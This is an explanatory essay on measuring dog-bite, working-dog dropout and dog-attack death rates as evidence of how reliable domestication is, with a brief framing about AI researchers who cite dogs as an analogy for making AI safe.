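# Dog bites and working-dog failures as measures of how reliable domestication is

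## What counts as a failure, and what a failure rate requires

Dogs descend from grey wolves and have lived with people, and been shaped for life around them, longer than any other domestic animal. Ancient DNA places them among hunter-gatherers at Pınarbaşı in Türkiye about 15,800 years ago and at Gough's Cave in England about 14,300 years ago, before anyone farmed, according to the University of Oxford's *Oldest genetic evidence for domestic dogs identified in Europe and Türkiye* (2026). Hundreds of millions of homes now contain a dog. Dogs still bite people, occasionally kill them, and often fail the programs that train them for work. How often they harm people depends heavily on what one counts and what one divides it by.

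People who study artificial intelligence also ask how reliable domestication is, because some of them cite dogs as evidence that people can make another kind of mind safe. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls dogs a "somewhat reassuring case study" but doesn't give the failure rate needed to support that description.

### Domestication and training

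Domestication changes a population genetically over many generations as its members live with humans and are selected by them. Training changes one animal's behavior through its own experience, and its offspring do not inherit the change.

Scholars disagree about what counts as domestication. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes dozens of published definitions and settles on one broad enough to include house mice and garden weeds: any change in a population's heritable traits that results from interaction with humans. The breadth of this definition hardly matters for dogs, but two conditions it retains do. The trait must be heritable, which excludes taming, conditioning and training, and the change must occur across a population. Working elephants in Asia are tamed but don't meet these conditions. According to *The Australian dingo*,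 which cites the geographer Jared Diamond, they are wild animals rather than members of a genetically distinct captive stock.

Under the population condition, only a rate across many dogs can count as evidence for or against the domestication of dogs, so a single mauling or a single patient Labrador is not enough.

Bites by ordinary pets are the failures most relevant to domestication. According to the review *Being a Dog*, the early stages of domestication in many species probably depended on an evolved reduction of fear and aggression toward humans. A guide-dog candidate's failure to ignore a squirrel is mainly evidence about training, and about whether trainers can teach a demanding skill to an already domesticated animal. The effects of domestication and training can't be fully separated, because every pet that bites also has a history of rearing and handling, and breeders select working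 dogs before anyone trains them.

### Defining the event

A failure rate requires defining the event, counting it, choosing the denominator (the population or amount of exposure to divide the count by), correcting for unreported events, and separating the causes, in that order. An error at any step affects the final rate, and defining the event is harder than it looks.

The simplest definition of a dog bite is contact between a dog's teeth and a person, but researchers often require more. *What is a dog bite?* (Oxley, Christley and Westgarth, 2019) compares the definitions used. One team required enough pressure to leave a visible mark, such as a welt or bruise, while health officials have generally required broken skin. One study excluded bites during play, and another classified them as unintentional. Several studies gave no definition, so each respondent decided what counted as a bite.

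People who have been bitten by dogs disagree about what counts as a bite. Oxley and colleagues surveyed 484 British adults who said a dog had bitten them. About 46% counted teeth on clothing alone as a bite, 63% counted teeth on skin that left no mark, and 81% counted contact that bruised. Agreement reached about 91% for punctures, and some of the remainder had probably misread the question. When asked about play, 45% said a playing dog's bite is not a real bite and 37% disagreed. The survey recruited through social media and 85% of respondents were women, so the percentages may not hold for the general public, but the sampling is less likely to explain the disagreement itself. People who had owned dogs had less than half the odds of calling unmarked skin contact a bite, so a survey that doesn't define the word will tend to miss mild bites among people who have lived with dogs.

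Grading the wound avoids some of this. *Dr. Ian Dunbar's Dog Bite Scale*, written by a veterinarian, sorts incidents into six levels by the injury alone and gives an outlook for the dog at each level.

| Level | What happened | Dunbar's outlook for the dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aggressive or unruly behavior; no teeth on skin | Very good, with basic training |
| 2 | Teeth touch skin but do not puncture it; shallow nicks and slight bleeding are possible | Very good, with basic training |
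| 3 | One to four punctures from a single bite, none deeper than half the length of the dog's canine teeth | Fair to good, if the owner complies |
| 4 | One to four punctures from a single bite, at least one of them deeper than that; often deep bruising, or tears in both directions from shaking | Poor |
| 5 | Several bites with at least two at Level 4, or several attacks with a Level 4 bite in each | Euthanasia recommended |
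| 6 | The victim dies | Euthanasia recommended |

Dog Star Daily's *The Bite Scale* explains that the scale is meant to separate how dangerous an incident was from how frightening it was. It is intended to measure bite inhibition, a dog's restraint in how hard it closes its jaws. Dunbar measures the depth of a bite against the dog's own teeth, so a terrier's Level 4 bite can be a shallower wound than a mastiff's Level 3. This makes sense for judging the dog, but it makes the scale a rougher guide to how badly the victim was hurt.

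Level 1 is not a bite under the definition above, but a figure often cited with the scale, Dunbar's "well over 99%" of dog incidents, counts Levels 1 and 2 together. A later sheet from the Dunbar Academy, *Bite Scale Perspective*, traces the figure to hospital data in which 92.4% of dog-bite cases scored 0 on the Injury Severity Score, meaning no injury, and 7.5% scored 1, meaning a minor injury. A shallow puncture is surely a minor injury, so some of that 7.5% could well be Level 3 bites. The hospital data support the claim that over 99% of cases involve little bodily damage, which is weaker than the claim that over 99% leave no puncture.

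Officials also change the scale when they adopt it. *Insights about the Epidemiology of Dog Bites in a Canadian City* (Caffrey, Rock and colleagues, 2019) describes its use in Calgary, where officers apply it to every complaint they investigate. Calgary added a Level 3.5 for repeated Level 3 bites. It files Levels 1 and 2 as "chases" and Levels 3 to 5 as "bites", so teeth on bare skin without a puncture count as a chase. The Alberta town of Wainwright wrote a version of the scale into law, and Level 2 in its *Responsible Pet Ownership* (2018) includes scratches from paws and nails.

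### Bitten or struck

Most national figures come from hospitals, which use a category wider than bites. Code W54 in the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), the coding system behind most injury statistics, is "Bitten or struck by dog" (NHS, *External causes of morbidity and mortality*). The classification does not define "struck", but in practice the word probably covers people whom a dog knocked down, pulled over or scratched. US death figures use the same category, as in *Number of Deaths Resulting from Being Bitten or Struck by a Dog* (2023).

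The US clinical version of the code, as listed by Skyscape, separates dog bites (W54.0) from strikes (W54.1), such as being knocked over by a dog. In England the last digit records where the incident happened, so W54.0 means bitten or struck by a dog at home. *English hospital episode data analysis (1998–2018)* covers 112,962 episodes under the combined English codes and calls them all "dog bite" admissions, a common shorthand.

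Using "bites" as shorthand for both bites and strikes doesn't distort the figures much overall. *Social Inequalities in Dog Bites and Strikes in Scotland* (Hooper, Buchanan-Smith and colleagues, 2025) used free-text notes to separate the two in 22,509 calls to Scotland's health advice line. Of these, 21,535 concerned bites only, 548 strikes only, and 426 both. Australian hospitals code bites and strikes separately. *Dog-related injuries*, a fact sheet from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, reports that of the 3,972 people they admitted in 2013–14, 3,644 had been bitten and 328 had been struck.

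The error is larger among older people. Strikes made up almost a quarter of Australian cases at age 65 and over, and more than half of all the people struck had fractures. A rise in "bitten or struck" admissions in this age group could partly reflect large, friendly dogs knocking over people whose hips break easily. Dogs also injure people without any aggression. *Dog-Related Falls Affecting the Lower Extremity* estimates that US emergency departments treated about 1.38 million dog-related falls between 2000 and 2023. In half of those that injured a leg or foot, the person had tripped over the dog or become tangled with it. These are real harms of keeping dogs, but they are little help in judging whether domestication has made dogs gentle.

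### Counting, and dividing the count

One dog bite can produce several records. Someone who phones an advice line, goes to the emergency department and is then admitted to hospital can leave three. Hooper and colleagues found 59,111 records of dog injuries across these three services, from 48,599 people. Counts of confirmed reports can also leave out real incidents. Between 2012 and 2017, Calgary logged 4,433 reports of aggression toward people or other animals and confirmed 2,906. Officers closed the rest as unfounded, but they could do so just because the victim never called back.

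With a count in hand, one can compute incidence, the number of new events in a population over a period. The choice of denominator then does much of the work. Take an invented town with 10,000 people, 2,000 dogs and 20 bites a year:

- Per person, the incidence is 2 bites per 1,000 people per year, or one for every 500 residents.
- Per dog-year, meaning one dog living for one year, it is 10 per 1,000, or one bite for every 100 dogs each year. If the risk is even across dogs and years, about one dog in nine will bite somebody during a twelve-year life.
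- Per hour of contact, supposing each dog spends ten hours a day around people, it is 20 bites in 7.3 million hours, or one every 365,000 hours.

Those lines describe the same dogs, but one in nine sounds alarming and one in 365,000 sounds reliable. The rates also respond to different changes. If the same 20 bites came from only 500 dogs, the rate per person would not change, but the rate per dog-year would quadruple. A health service planning its clinics needs the rate per person, while the rate per dog-year is a better measure of how reliable dogs are. The rate per hour spent with people would be better still for comparing a dog that lives among people with one that spends its days alone in a yard, but hospital records do not include those hours.

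The choice of denominator changes real figures in the same way. AIHW's *Common pets* reports 9,542 hospital admissions for dog injuries in Australia in 2021–22, or 37 per 100,000 people. It also cites an industry survey's estimate of about 5.1 million dogs, which gives roughly 187 admissions per 100,000 dogs, or one a year for every 530 or so dogs. AIHW's *Contact with living things* reports 36.1 per 100,000 people for 2023–24, but this can't be compared directly with the earlier 37 because it covers only bites and adjusts for age. On that newer measure, the rate more than doubled in the decade to 2023–24.

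### Missing reports

Underreporting is the gap between the events that happen and those that a record captures. Suppose the invented town's 20 bites are only the ones seen by a doctor, and that four in five bites never are. The true count is then 100 a year, and the rate rises from one bite per 100 dogs to one per 20. Uncertainty that large can easily hide the differences researchers hope to find between breeds or laws.

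The gap between recorded and actual bites also changes over time. Emergency attendances for dog injuries in Scotland rose steeply from 2015, but Hooper and colleagues attribute most of the rise to more complete records. They had found the cases largely through an optional field, which staff completed for 18% of records in 2011/12 and 95% in 2018/19. Some bites are also more likely to go unrecorded than others. In the survey by Oxley and colleagues, 24% said they would be unlikely to seek medical care for a bite from their own dog. Hogue, Howell and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* that admissions overstate the large-dog share of all bites, because large dogs do more damage and so send more people to hospital. Multiplying the whole count by a single factor would not correct this bias.

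### Whose failure a bite is

Every bite that wounds a person is a failure of safety, but only some are failures of the dog. A dog may bite because it is afraid or in pain, because it is guarding food or a doorway, or because a handler told it to. *Management Strategies for Common Animal Bites in Pediatrics* lists sudden movements that alarm the dog, and entry into its territory, among the causes of bites to children. A police dog that seizes a suspect on command has done what it was trained to do. If it seizes a bystander, the fault may lie with the dog, the handler or the order.

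It is sounder to count every bite first and sort the causes afterwards than to leave out the excusable ones. Nearly every bite has some explanation, so an analyst who accepted enough excuses could bring the rate close to zero. A dog safe enough for a family home also has to tolerate a fair amount of fear and clumsy handling without biting, since both happen in homes.

The sorting is difficult because the records lack detail. AIHW's 2021–22 admissions data omit the place of injury in 6,221 of 9,542 cases and the victim's activity in 8,156. Calgary's officers do record circumstances, but they must choose whichever option seems most relevant from a list that includes "guard dog", "provoked" and "tethered", even though all three apply to a chained guard dog that someone has teased. Hogue and colleagues add that some studies compare biting dogs with dogs that have never bitten anyone, while others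 compare them with dogs that have not bitten a particular kind of victim, so a "risk factor" may not mean the same thing from one study to the next.

Dropping out of a training program is a different kind of event from a bite, and nobody need get hurt. A person decides that the dog has not met a standard the program chose, usually before anyone relies on the dog. The dropout rate is the share of dogs that enter a working program and do not qualify. It can't be interpreted without knowing when counting starts, because a program that counts from birth will lose more dogs than one that counts from the start of formal training. If a program raises its standard, its dropout rate rises even though the dogs have not changed, and the dogs that do qualify are probably safer. A dropout is often a sign that screening worked, while a bite happens despite whatever screening there was. The units also differ,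 since bites are counted over dog-years and dropouts as a share of entrants. Adding the two rates, or comparing a high dropout rate with a low bite rate as if they measured the same thing, therefore has no clear meaning.

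## Estimating how many people are bitten each year

The most quoted figure is that dogs bite about 4.5 million Americans a year. It is based on 236 bites that people reported in telephone interviews in 2001–2003. Hospitals and local officials see many more than 236 cases, but they miss bites that are never treated or reported. An estimate of the total therefore has to start from the surveys and use the other records as a check.

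### Asking households

Only a survey of the general population can count bites that nobody treated or reported. Sacks, Kresnow and Houston (1996) made the first national US estimate in *Dog bites: how big a problem?*, using a 1994 telephone survey of 5,238 randomly dialed households. They weighted the answers to match the national population and estimated 4,494,083 bites a year, or 18 per 1,000 people. About 757,000 people, or 3 per 1,000, had bites that needed medical attention.

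Writers often give the 1994 figure as 4.7 million. *Dog-Bite-Related Fatalities*, a 1997 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), cites the same paper for 4.7 million people, or 1.8% of the population, without explaining the extra 200,000. They are probably teenagers aged 15 to 17. *Dog bites*, a critique by the National Canine Research Council, a dog-advocacy group, notes that the researchers had no data on that age group and had to estimate a rate for it. About 11 million Americans were that age, and 19 bites per 1,000 would add about 200,000. A later CDC fact sheet, *Dog Bite*, still gives 4.7 million in the present tense.

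Gilchrist, Sacks and colleagues (2008), in *Dog bites: still a problem?*, repeated the 1994 survey with 9,684 households in 2001–2003. They estimated that dogs bit 4,521,300 people a year and that 885,000 of them, about 19%, needed medical attention. The total was nearly the same as in 1994, but the population had grown, so the rate was about 13% lower, at close to 1.5% of the population. The adult rate hardly changed. The rate among children fell by 47%, from 24.5 to 13.1 per 1,000, according to figures quoted by Dhand, Gyeltshen and colleagues (2011) in *Dog Bites in Humans and Estimating Human Rabies Mortality*. The fall is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because it is based on 92 child bites in the first survey and 79 in the larger second one. With counts that small, the true fall could be anywhere from about 28% to 60%, and that range doesn't account for the survey's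 weighting.

The National Canine Research Council describes these as the only two broad national telephone surveys of dog bites in the United States, which helps explain why the 4.5 million estimate has lasted so long.

The British figure comes from a survey of part of one small town in Cheshire, in north-west England, reported in *How many people have been bitten by dogs?* (Westgarth, Brooke and Christley, 2018). In the summer of 2015, interviewers visited 1,280 households, knocking up to five times, and left questionnaires for household members aged five and over. Of the 694 people who replied, thirteen said a dog had bitten them in the past twelve months, which gives a rate of 18.7 per 1,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 11.0 to 31.8). About a quarter (172 people) had been bitten at some point in their lives. Of the bites they described, one per person, a third had needed medical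 treatment and one (0.6%) had led to a hospital admission.

Westgarth and colleagues note that their annual rate almost exactly matches the American ones. The match is partly luck, because their rate is based on thirteen cases and could easily have been 12 or 28 per 1,000 people. Their confidence interval does exclude the rate that British writers had often cited, 740 bites per 100,000 people (7.4 per 1,000), for which Westgarth and colleagues could find no clear source.

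### How far to trust the surveys

The three surveys share several weaknesses, so their agreement can't rule out a common error. Neither US survey defined a bite, so the disagreement over what counts as one affects both. *When Affection Becomes Risk*, a survey of Thai dog owners, shows how much the wording and the sample matter. Of 1,053 owners, 45% said their own dogs had bitten or scratched them, and about 8% of those said it happened every day. Daily injuries are probably from rough play. Surveying only owners also leaves out everyone who avoids dogs.

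The response rate was 56% in the first US survey and 48% in the second, and in Cheshire 44% of the people who received a questionnaire returned it. People who have been bitten may be keener to reply. In the extreme case where none of the 897 people in Cheshire who didn't respond had been bitten, the rate would fall from 18.7 to about 8 per 1,000. Westgarth and colleagues suspect that owners of several dogs, who had more bites, were more likely to take part. They also left out children under five, whom many researchers think are at high risk, and this may have lowered the rate.

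The effect of memory errors on the estimate is harder to judge. The National Canine Research Council considers recall of minor events over a year unreliable, while Westgarth and colleagues argue that bites are rare and upsetting enough to remember. Forgetting lowers the count, but people also tend to remember old events as more recent than they were, which raises it. If three of the thirteen Cheshire bites had happened fourteen months before the survey, the rate would drop to about 14 per 1,000.

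The Cheshire answers allow a rough check. Respondents were about 53 on average, using the midpoint of each age band, and together they reported 301 bites over their lifetimes. That is about 8 bites per 1,000 people per year, less than half the rate for the past twelve months. Some of the gap must come from minor bites that people forgot over the decades. Misdated bites in the recent figure, a real increase, or chance could also explain some of it. A range of 10 to 20 per 1,000 is a fairer estimate than any single number.

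### Emergency departments

Emergency records don't depend on memory, and they contain many more cases. But they omit anyone who went to a family doctor or an urgent care clinic, or who washed the wound at home. In the United States, the main source is a sample of 66 hospitals, which the CDC uses to estimate national totals. Loder (2019) used these data in *The demographics of dog bites in the United States* and calculated an average of 337,103 emergency visits a year for dog bites in 2005–2013, or 1.1 per 1,000 people. Hospitals admitted 1.7% of these patients.

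*Emergency Department Visits and Inpatient Stays Involving Dog Bites, 2008* (Holmquist and Elixhauser, 2010) used a separate set of hospital databases and estimated 316,200 emergency visits for that year. The 66-hospital sample gives 333,235, about 5% more. This agreement is good evidence that the emergency total is roughly right. Emergency departments treat a minority of the bites that receive medical care. The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) reports about 334,000 emergency patients a year and another 466,000 seen in other medical settings.

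The US rate of emergency visits for dog bites has been fairly steady. Tuckel and Milczarski (2020), in *The changing epidemiology of dog bite injuries in the United States, 2005–2018*, found 108.9 visits per 100,000 people in 2005, a peak of 115.5 in 2011 and 107.0 in 2018. Rates among people under 20 fell steeply after 2012, while those among adults rose over the whole period. The number of pet dogs grew from about 68 million in 2000 to 89.7 million in 2017. The CDC's *Publications on Dog Bites* estimates 368,245 emergency patients in 2001, or one visit for every 185 dogs using the 2000 dog count. The 2017 figures give one for every 253. Dogs may have become safer, but Tuckel and Milczarski also report that a growing share of them weigh under 25 pounds, and a small dog's bite is less likely to need hospital treatment.

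England has no comparable emergency count. Tulloch, Owczarczak-Garstecka and colleagues (2021), in *English hospital episode data analysis (1998–2018)*, found only 11 hospitals whose emergency records coded dog bites. Those hospitals admitted 2.05% of their dog-bite patients. The researchers divided the national number of people admitted for dog bites through emergency departments by that percentage, which gave about 207,000 attendances a year. Any error in the percentage carries over into the total, and their interval runs from about 134,000 to 457,000.

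### Hospital admissions

Hospital admissions are the most complete records of nonfatal injuries. Tulloch and colleagues found that in England, the admission rate for people bitten or struck by dogs rose from 6.34 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 14.99 in 2018.

The whole increase was among adults, whose rate tripled from 4.76 to 14.99. The rate for children aged 14 and under varied between about 13 and 16 with no clear trend. Better record-keeping is unlikely to explain the increase on its own, because it should have raised the children's rate too. Serious bites to adults may have become more common, or hospitals may have become more willing to admit adults for surgery or intravenous antibiotics. The admission figures can't distinguish between these two explanations.

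Hospital admissions for dog bites in England have continued to rise. BBC's *Rise in 'dog bite' hospital admissions* gives 7,227 cases in the year to February 2015, against 4,110 ten years earlier. Vet Times reports almost 9,300 for 2022–23, and BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?* gives almost 11,000 for 2023–24, or about 19 per 100,000 people. The last two figures imply an 18% rise in one year, but they come from different compilers, who may have counted differently. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents puts the 2023–24 rise at 11%, according to V2 Radio's *Deaths from dog bites surge more than 200% in a year* (2026), but the society's total of 12,423 probably includes parts of the United Kingdom outside England. Wales started with a higher rate than England, and its rate rose from 16.3 per 100,000 in 2014 to 23.7 in 2022, according to the University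 of Liverpool's *Wales sees significant rise in hospital admissions due to dog bites* (2024).

Holmquist and Elixhauser counted 9,500 American hospital stays for dog bites in 2008, or 3.1 per 100,000 people, up from 2.0 in 1993. England's rate ten years later was almost five times as high, although the household surveys found similar bite rates in the two countries. Differences in bite severity are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of it probably comes from differences in when hospitals admit people and how they record admissions, so admission rates are a poor way to compare dogs across countries. Even within one country, admission is a rough measure of how severe the bite was. In 43% of the American stays, the main diagnosis was an infection of the skin or the tissue beneath it, and open wounds of the limbs accounted for another 22%.

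National estimates for the same year can also disagree. In *Hospitalizations for Dog Bite Injuries*, Quinlan and Sacks (1999) used discharge records to estimate 5,991 US hospitalizations in 1994. They acknowledged that another team's emergency data implied about 13,000.

### Reports to officials

Animal-control records include details hospitals seldom collect, such as the dog's owner and vaccination status, but they miss most bites, even where the law requires a report. Texas requires anyone who knows of a bite or scratch that could transmit rabies to report it. *A look at the incidence and risk factors for dog bites* (Hasoon, Shipp and Hasoon, 2020) counted 6,683 reports from the unincorporated parts of Harris County, around Houston, between 2013 and 2016. The 2016 rate was 8.73 per 10,000 people, which the paper calculates is 5.5% of the rate national estimates would predict, suggesting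 that about one bite in eighteen was reported.

Some unreported bites are serious enough to need hospital treatment. Tuckel and Milczarski found 10,280 bites in New York City's reporting system for 2015–2017, while the city's emergency departments treated 44,947. The reports equaled only 23% of the emergency cases, and some of the reported bites may not have been treated in an emergency department.

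Reported bites are not representative of all bites. Strays accounted for 15.6% of the Harris County reports, compared with under 10% in population surveys. Hasoon and colleagues suggest that victims worry more about disease from a stray. Families are less likely to report their own pets, and the same is true of minor bites to owners and relatives, according to AVMA's *CDC releases epidemiologic survey of dog bites in 2001*. Animal-control records therefore tend to understate the share of bites by family dogs.

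Police and court figures are narrower still, because they count offenses by owners. The BBC reports 772 prosecutions in England and Wales in the year to June 2024 for letting a dog injure someone in a public place, while hospitals there admit more than 11,000 people a year for injuries from dogs. When asked in 2024 how many people dogs had injured in the UK, the Office for National Statistics said it did not hold that information.

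### From a bite to a hospital bed

These sources show roughly how many dog bites in the US reach each level of care. The last column is the number of US dogs (61.6 million, according to the AVMA) divided by the number of people at each level.

| Level of care | People a year | Per 1,000 people bitten | Dog-years for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bite, 2001–2003 | 4,521,300 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Any medical treatment, 2001–2003 | 885,000 | 196 | 70 |
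| Emergency department, 2001 | 368,245 | 81 | 167 |
| Hospital admission | 6,300 to 9,200 | 1.4 to 2.0 | 6,700 to 9,800 |

About one in five people bitten gets treatment, and about two in five of those treated go to an emergency department. Hospitals admit one in every 40 to 60 of these emergency patients. The table's figures for admissions come from applying Loder's 1.7% and the 2.5% that Holmquist and Elixhauser found in 2008 to the 2001 emergency visits. Deaths are rarer still, at about 17 a year in the 1990s.

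The Cheshire answers suggest that people in England seek care more readily. Of 1,000 bites like those reported in Cheshire, about 330 would need treatment, 190 would lead to an emergency visit and 6 to an admission. The admission figure is based on one person, so the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 3%. The emergency figure has better support. Tulloch and colleagues estimated 207,000 attendances a year, which is about 400 per 100,000 people, or roughly one for every five bites at the Cheshire rate.

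The share of bites that get treatment also varies with the victim's age. In 1994, 6.4 children per 1,000 had a bite that received medical attention, compared with 2 adults per 1,000. That was about one in four of all bites to children and one in eight of all bites to adults. Sacks and colleagues took this to mean that children's bites were more serious. The National Canine Research Council answers that parents may worry more about a child's wound than about their own, and the survey had no measure of severity that could settle the question.

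### Bites per dog

The figure in the table closest to a failure rate for pet dogs is one bite per 14 dog-years. It doesn't depend much on which dog count is used. Tuckel and Milczarski's count of 68 million dogs for 2000 would make it one in 15, and the 1994 survey, with a dog population of 52 to 55 million, gives about one in 12. If a dog spends ten hours a day around people, one bite per 14 dog-years works out to one per 50,000 or so hours around people.

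The average is misleading about individual dogs. It comes to 0.9 bites per dog over a twelve-year life, and if every dog carried the same risk, about 60% would bite somebody at some point. If instead one dog in ten did all the biting, each of those dogs would bite someone about every sixteen months, and the national total would be the same. The surveys asked people about bites and did not track dogs, so they can't show which pattern is closer to the truth. The difference matters because a small group of repeat biters could in principle be found and managed, while a low risk spread over every dog could not.

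Some evidence suggests that bites cluster among people. Of the 172 people in Cheshire who had ever been bitten, 42% had been bitten more than once, and one reported nine bites. People who owned several dogs had about three times the odds of ever having been bitten as people who owned none. Gilchrist and colleagues also found that the bite rate rose with the number of dogs in a household. Their total counts people bitten, so a puppy that nips its owner twenty times in a year adds only one to it. Dividing that total by the number of dogs therefore understates the number of bites per dog, though it may overstate the share of dogs that bite.

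### Where dogs roam

Most pet dogs in the United States and Britain spend their lives indoors, behind a fence or on a lead. The evidence does not clearly show that bite rates are far higher in countries where many dogs roam.

Dhand and colleagues interviewed people who came to three hospitals in Bhutan for rabies vaccine after a bite. The annual bite rate was about 285 per 100,000 people in one hospital's area, 294 in another and 870 in the third, and strays were responsible for 71% of the bites. These rates include only bites for which people sought care, so the fair comparison is with the American rate of about 300 treated bites per 100,000, which is close to the rate in two of the three areas. Because Bhutan has rabies and the vaccine is free, people there also seek care for scratches that few Americans would show to a doctor, which would raise the Bhutanese rates.

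Tenzin, Hikufe and colleagues surveyed 3,726 households in northern Namibia for *Dog ecology and rabies knowledge, attitude and practice (KAP)* (2024) and found between 262 and 1,369 bites per 100,000 people a year, depending on the region. About 93% of the dogs had owners but roamed freely, and there was one dog for every 5.4 people. That is roughly one bite for every 13 to 70 dog-years, no worse than the American figure. The survey probably missed many small bites, because one adult answered for a household of eight on average, and the questionnaire was about rabies and covered the past two years.

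Other surveys vary just as widely. In Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, *Owned dog population profile, dog ownership and bite risk determinants* records 59 bites among 11,150 people in 2023, or 0.5%. In KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa, *Dog Bite Histories and Response to Incidents in Canine Rabies-Enzootic KwaZulu-Natal* reports that 12.7% of households had a member bitten in the past year. Differences in how the researchers asked could explain much of this variation. Free roaming more clearly affects whose dog bites. When the KwaZulu-Natal households could identify the dog, it belonged to a neighbor in 71% of cases and to the victim in 12%.

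## Counting deaths from dog attacks

Dogs killed 96 people in the United States in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2018. Death records are much more complete than bite records, because every death needs a certificate and most bites leave no paperwork. But deaths are so rare that in a country the size of Britain, a few late certificates can create or hide a trend.

### How a death enters the count

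In England and Wales, a coroner certifies the cause of a violent or unnatural death after an inquest. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) then codes everything on the certificate and selects one underlying cause, which for an injury means the circumstances that produced it. If a dog tears open an artery and the victim bleeds to death, the underlying cause is "bitten or struck by dog", code W54. The certificate rarely names the breed. In the United States, medical examiners and coroners certify these deaths, and the CDC compiles the totals. Its *Number of Deaths Resulting from Being Bitten or Struck by a Dog* excludes people who died of rabies after a bite.

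A death is coded correctly only if someone works out what happened. *Fatal Dog Maulings in Colorado* (Zarei and Kelly, 2025) describes a 68-year-old woman who died outdoors, her clothes shredded. State wildlife officers joined the investigation because a wild animal seemed possible, but the pattern of the wounds pointed to dogs. Dogs also sometimes feed on people who have died of something else, and without a witness it can be hard to tell which wounds came before death.

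Lists compiled from news reports give different totals from death certificates. For 2023, Dogster's *Dog Bite Statistics* gives the campaign group DogsBite.org's count of 63 American deaths, while death certificates give 96. Newspapers probably miss some people who die in hospital weeks later, and some who die after a friendly dog knocks them down. But news reports often describe the dogs and the circumstances, which certificates rarely do, so researchers studying causes often start with news reports.

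### The rise in the United States

The CDC counted 468 deaths from dog attacks in 2011–2021, an average of 43 a year, but deaths rose sharply toward the end of that period. There were about 35 a year from 2011 to 2018. The Week's *Dog attacks are on the rise* gives the CDC figures for 2019 to 2022 as 48, 62, 81 and 98. Rosenberg & Gluck's *How Many People Are Killed by Dogs Each Year?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the same database, gives 96 for 2023. These figures are consistent with Langley and Kearney's *Animal-Related Fatalities in the United States (2018-2023)* (2025), which attributes 26.2% of 1,604 deaths, or 420, to dogs. An unsigned web article, *Why Dog Bite Fatalities Are Skyrocketing and What We Are Missing*, gives 127 for 2024. The article is a poor source, but its figure is a reason not to assume that deaths have leveled off.

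The table below gives deaths per person and per dog. Its first row uses the average from Langley's *Human fatalities resulting from dog attacks in the United States, 1979-2005* (2009) and the 1994 estimate of about 55 million dogs. The other rows assume 80 to 90 million dogs. InsuranceNewsNet's *Dog-Related Injury Claims on the Rise in 2025* gives the AVMA's current figure as about 90 million.

| Period | Deaths a year | Per million people | Per million dog-years |
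|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2005 | 19 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 2011–2021 | 43 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 96 | 0.29 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

Growth in the number of people or dogs can't explain the recent rise. Dog numbers alone could account for it only if the country had well over 200 million dogs in 2023. Chance can't explain it either, because if the true average were 35 deaths a year, a count above 47 would be unusual. The comparison with 1979–2005 is less exact because death certificates before 1999 used an older code that covered only bites.

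The cause of the rise is less clear. Langley and Kearney think it is likely to reflect pet adoptions during the pandemic and the extra time people spent at home, though that can't be tested with national totals. Time at home doesn't easily explain 2022 and 2023, when deaths stayed near 100 after lockdowns had ended. The Week quotes a dog-aggression researcher who blames poor socialization of puppies during lockdown, which would explain the later years better. None of these explains why there were already 48 deaths in 2019, before the pandemic, slightly more than chance would usually produce.

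### Small counts in Britain and Europe

In England and Wales, 69 people died from dog bites or strikes between 2001 and 2021, about 3.3 a year or 0.06 per million people. Lightning killed about one person a year over the same period. The worst year was 2011, with six deaths. With an average of 3.3, chance alone would produce six or more deaths in about one year in nine, or two or three years in the period, even if dogs and their owners did not change.

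A doubling from four deaths one year to eight the next is also weak evidence that the risk has changed. If the risk is the same in both years and twelve people die in total, each death is equally likely to fall in either year. A split at least as uneven as eight to four would then happen 39% of the time.

A real rise in deaths can also go unnoticed when the numbers are small. English hospital admissions for dog injuries more than doubled between 1998 and 2018, while deaths showed no clear trend. The extra admissions might have been mostly for milder injuries. But if deaths had gradually doubled over the 21 years to 2021, about 29 of the 69 would have fallen in the first half and 40 in the second. Even with no underlying rise, chance would produce a gap that wide nearly a quarter of the time.

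Part of the sharp rise in the most recent British figures probably comes from delays in registering deaths. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) counted six deaths in the UK in 2022 and 20 in 2023, according to V2 Radio. If the risk were equal in both years, 26 deaths would split at least this unevenly less than 1% of the time. However, official figures for England and Wales count deaths by the date they were registered, usually after an inquest. News reports had counted at least nine deaths there by 10 October 2022, so at least three deaths from 2022 probably appear in the 2023 total. Moving three back gives nine deaths in 2022 and 17 in 2023, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time.

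The two years together are much stronger evidence of a rise. They average 13 deaths a year, more than three times the earlier rate even after allowing for Scotland and Northern Ireland, and neither the human nor the dog population grew nearly that much. The rise coincided with the spread of the XL Bully.

Published totals for 2023 range from about 15 to 20, and all of them could be correct because they are counted differently. RoSPA's *Annual Review of Accidents 2026* (2026) combines records from all four UK nations. One set of ONS figures covers England alone, and another covers England and Wales but stops at September 2023. News-based lists generally count deaths by the date of the attack. A total of 15 for England and Wales would be 0.25 deaths per million people, and 20 for the UK is 0.29, about the same as the American rate that year.

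For earlier years, *How the forensic multidisciplinary approach can solve a fatal dog pack attack* (Di Nunzio, Della Valle and colleagues, 2023) quotes rates of 0.09 deaths per million people in Europe, 0.11 in the United States, 0.07 in Canada and 0.04 in Australia. *Bitten or struck by dog* (Sarenbo and Svensson, 2021) found that deaths in the European Union rose by 5.6% a year between 1995 and 2016, faster than the number of dogs. National rates ranged from zero in Ireland and Luxembourg to 0.45 per million in Hungary. At the European average rate, Luxembourg would have had only about one death in those 22 years, so its zero could easily be due to chance. Ireland would have had about eight, so its zero probably reflects a real difference or a gap in the data.

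### Who dies, and where

In the United States, children under five were more than twice as likely to be killed by dogs as people in other age groups in 2018–2022, according to KFF Health News. Rosenberg & Gluck report that people over 55 account for the most deaths, which is compatible with young children's higher risk because there are several times as many people over 55 as under five.

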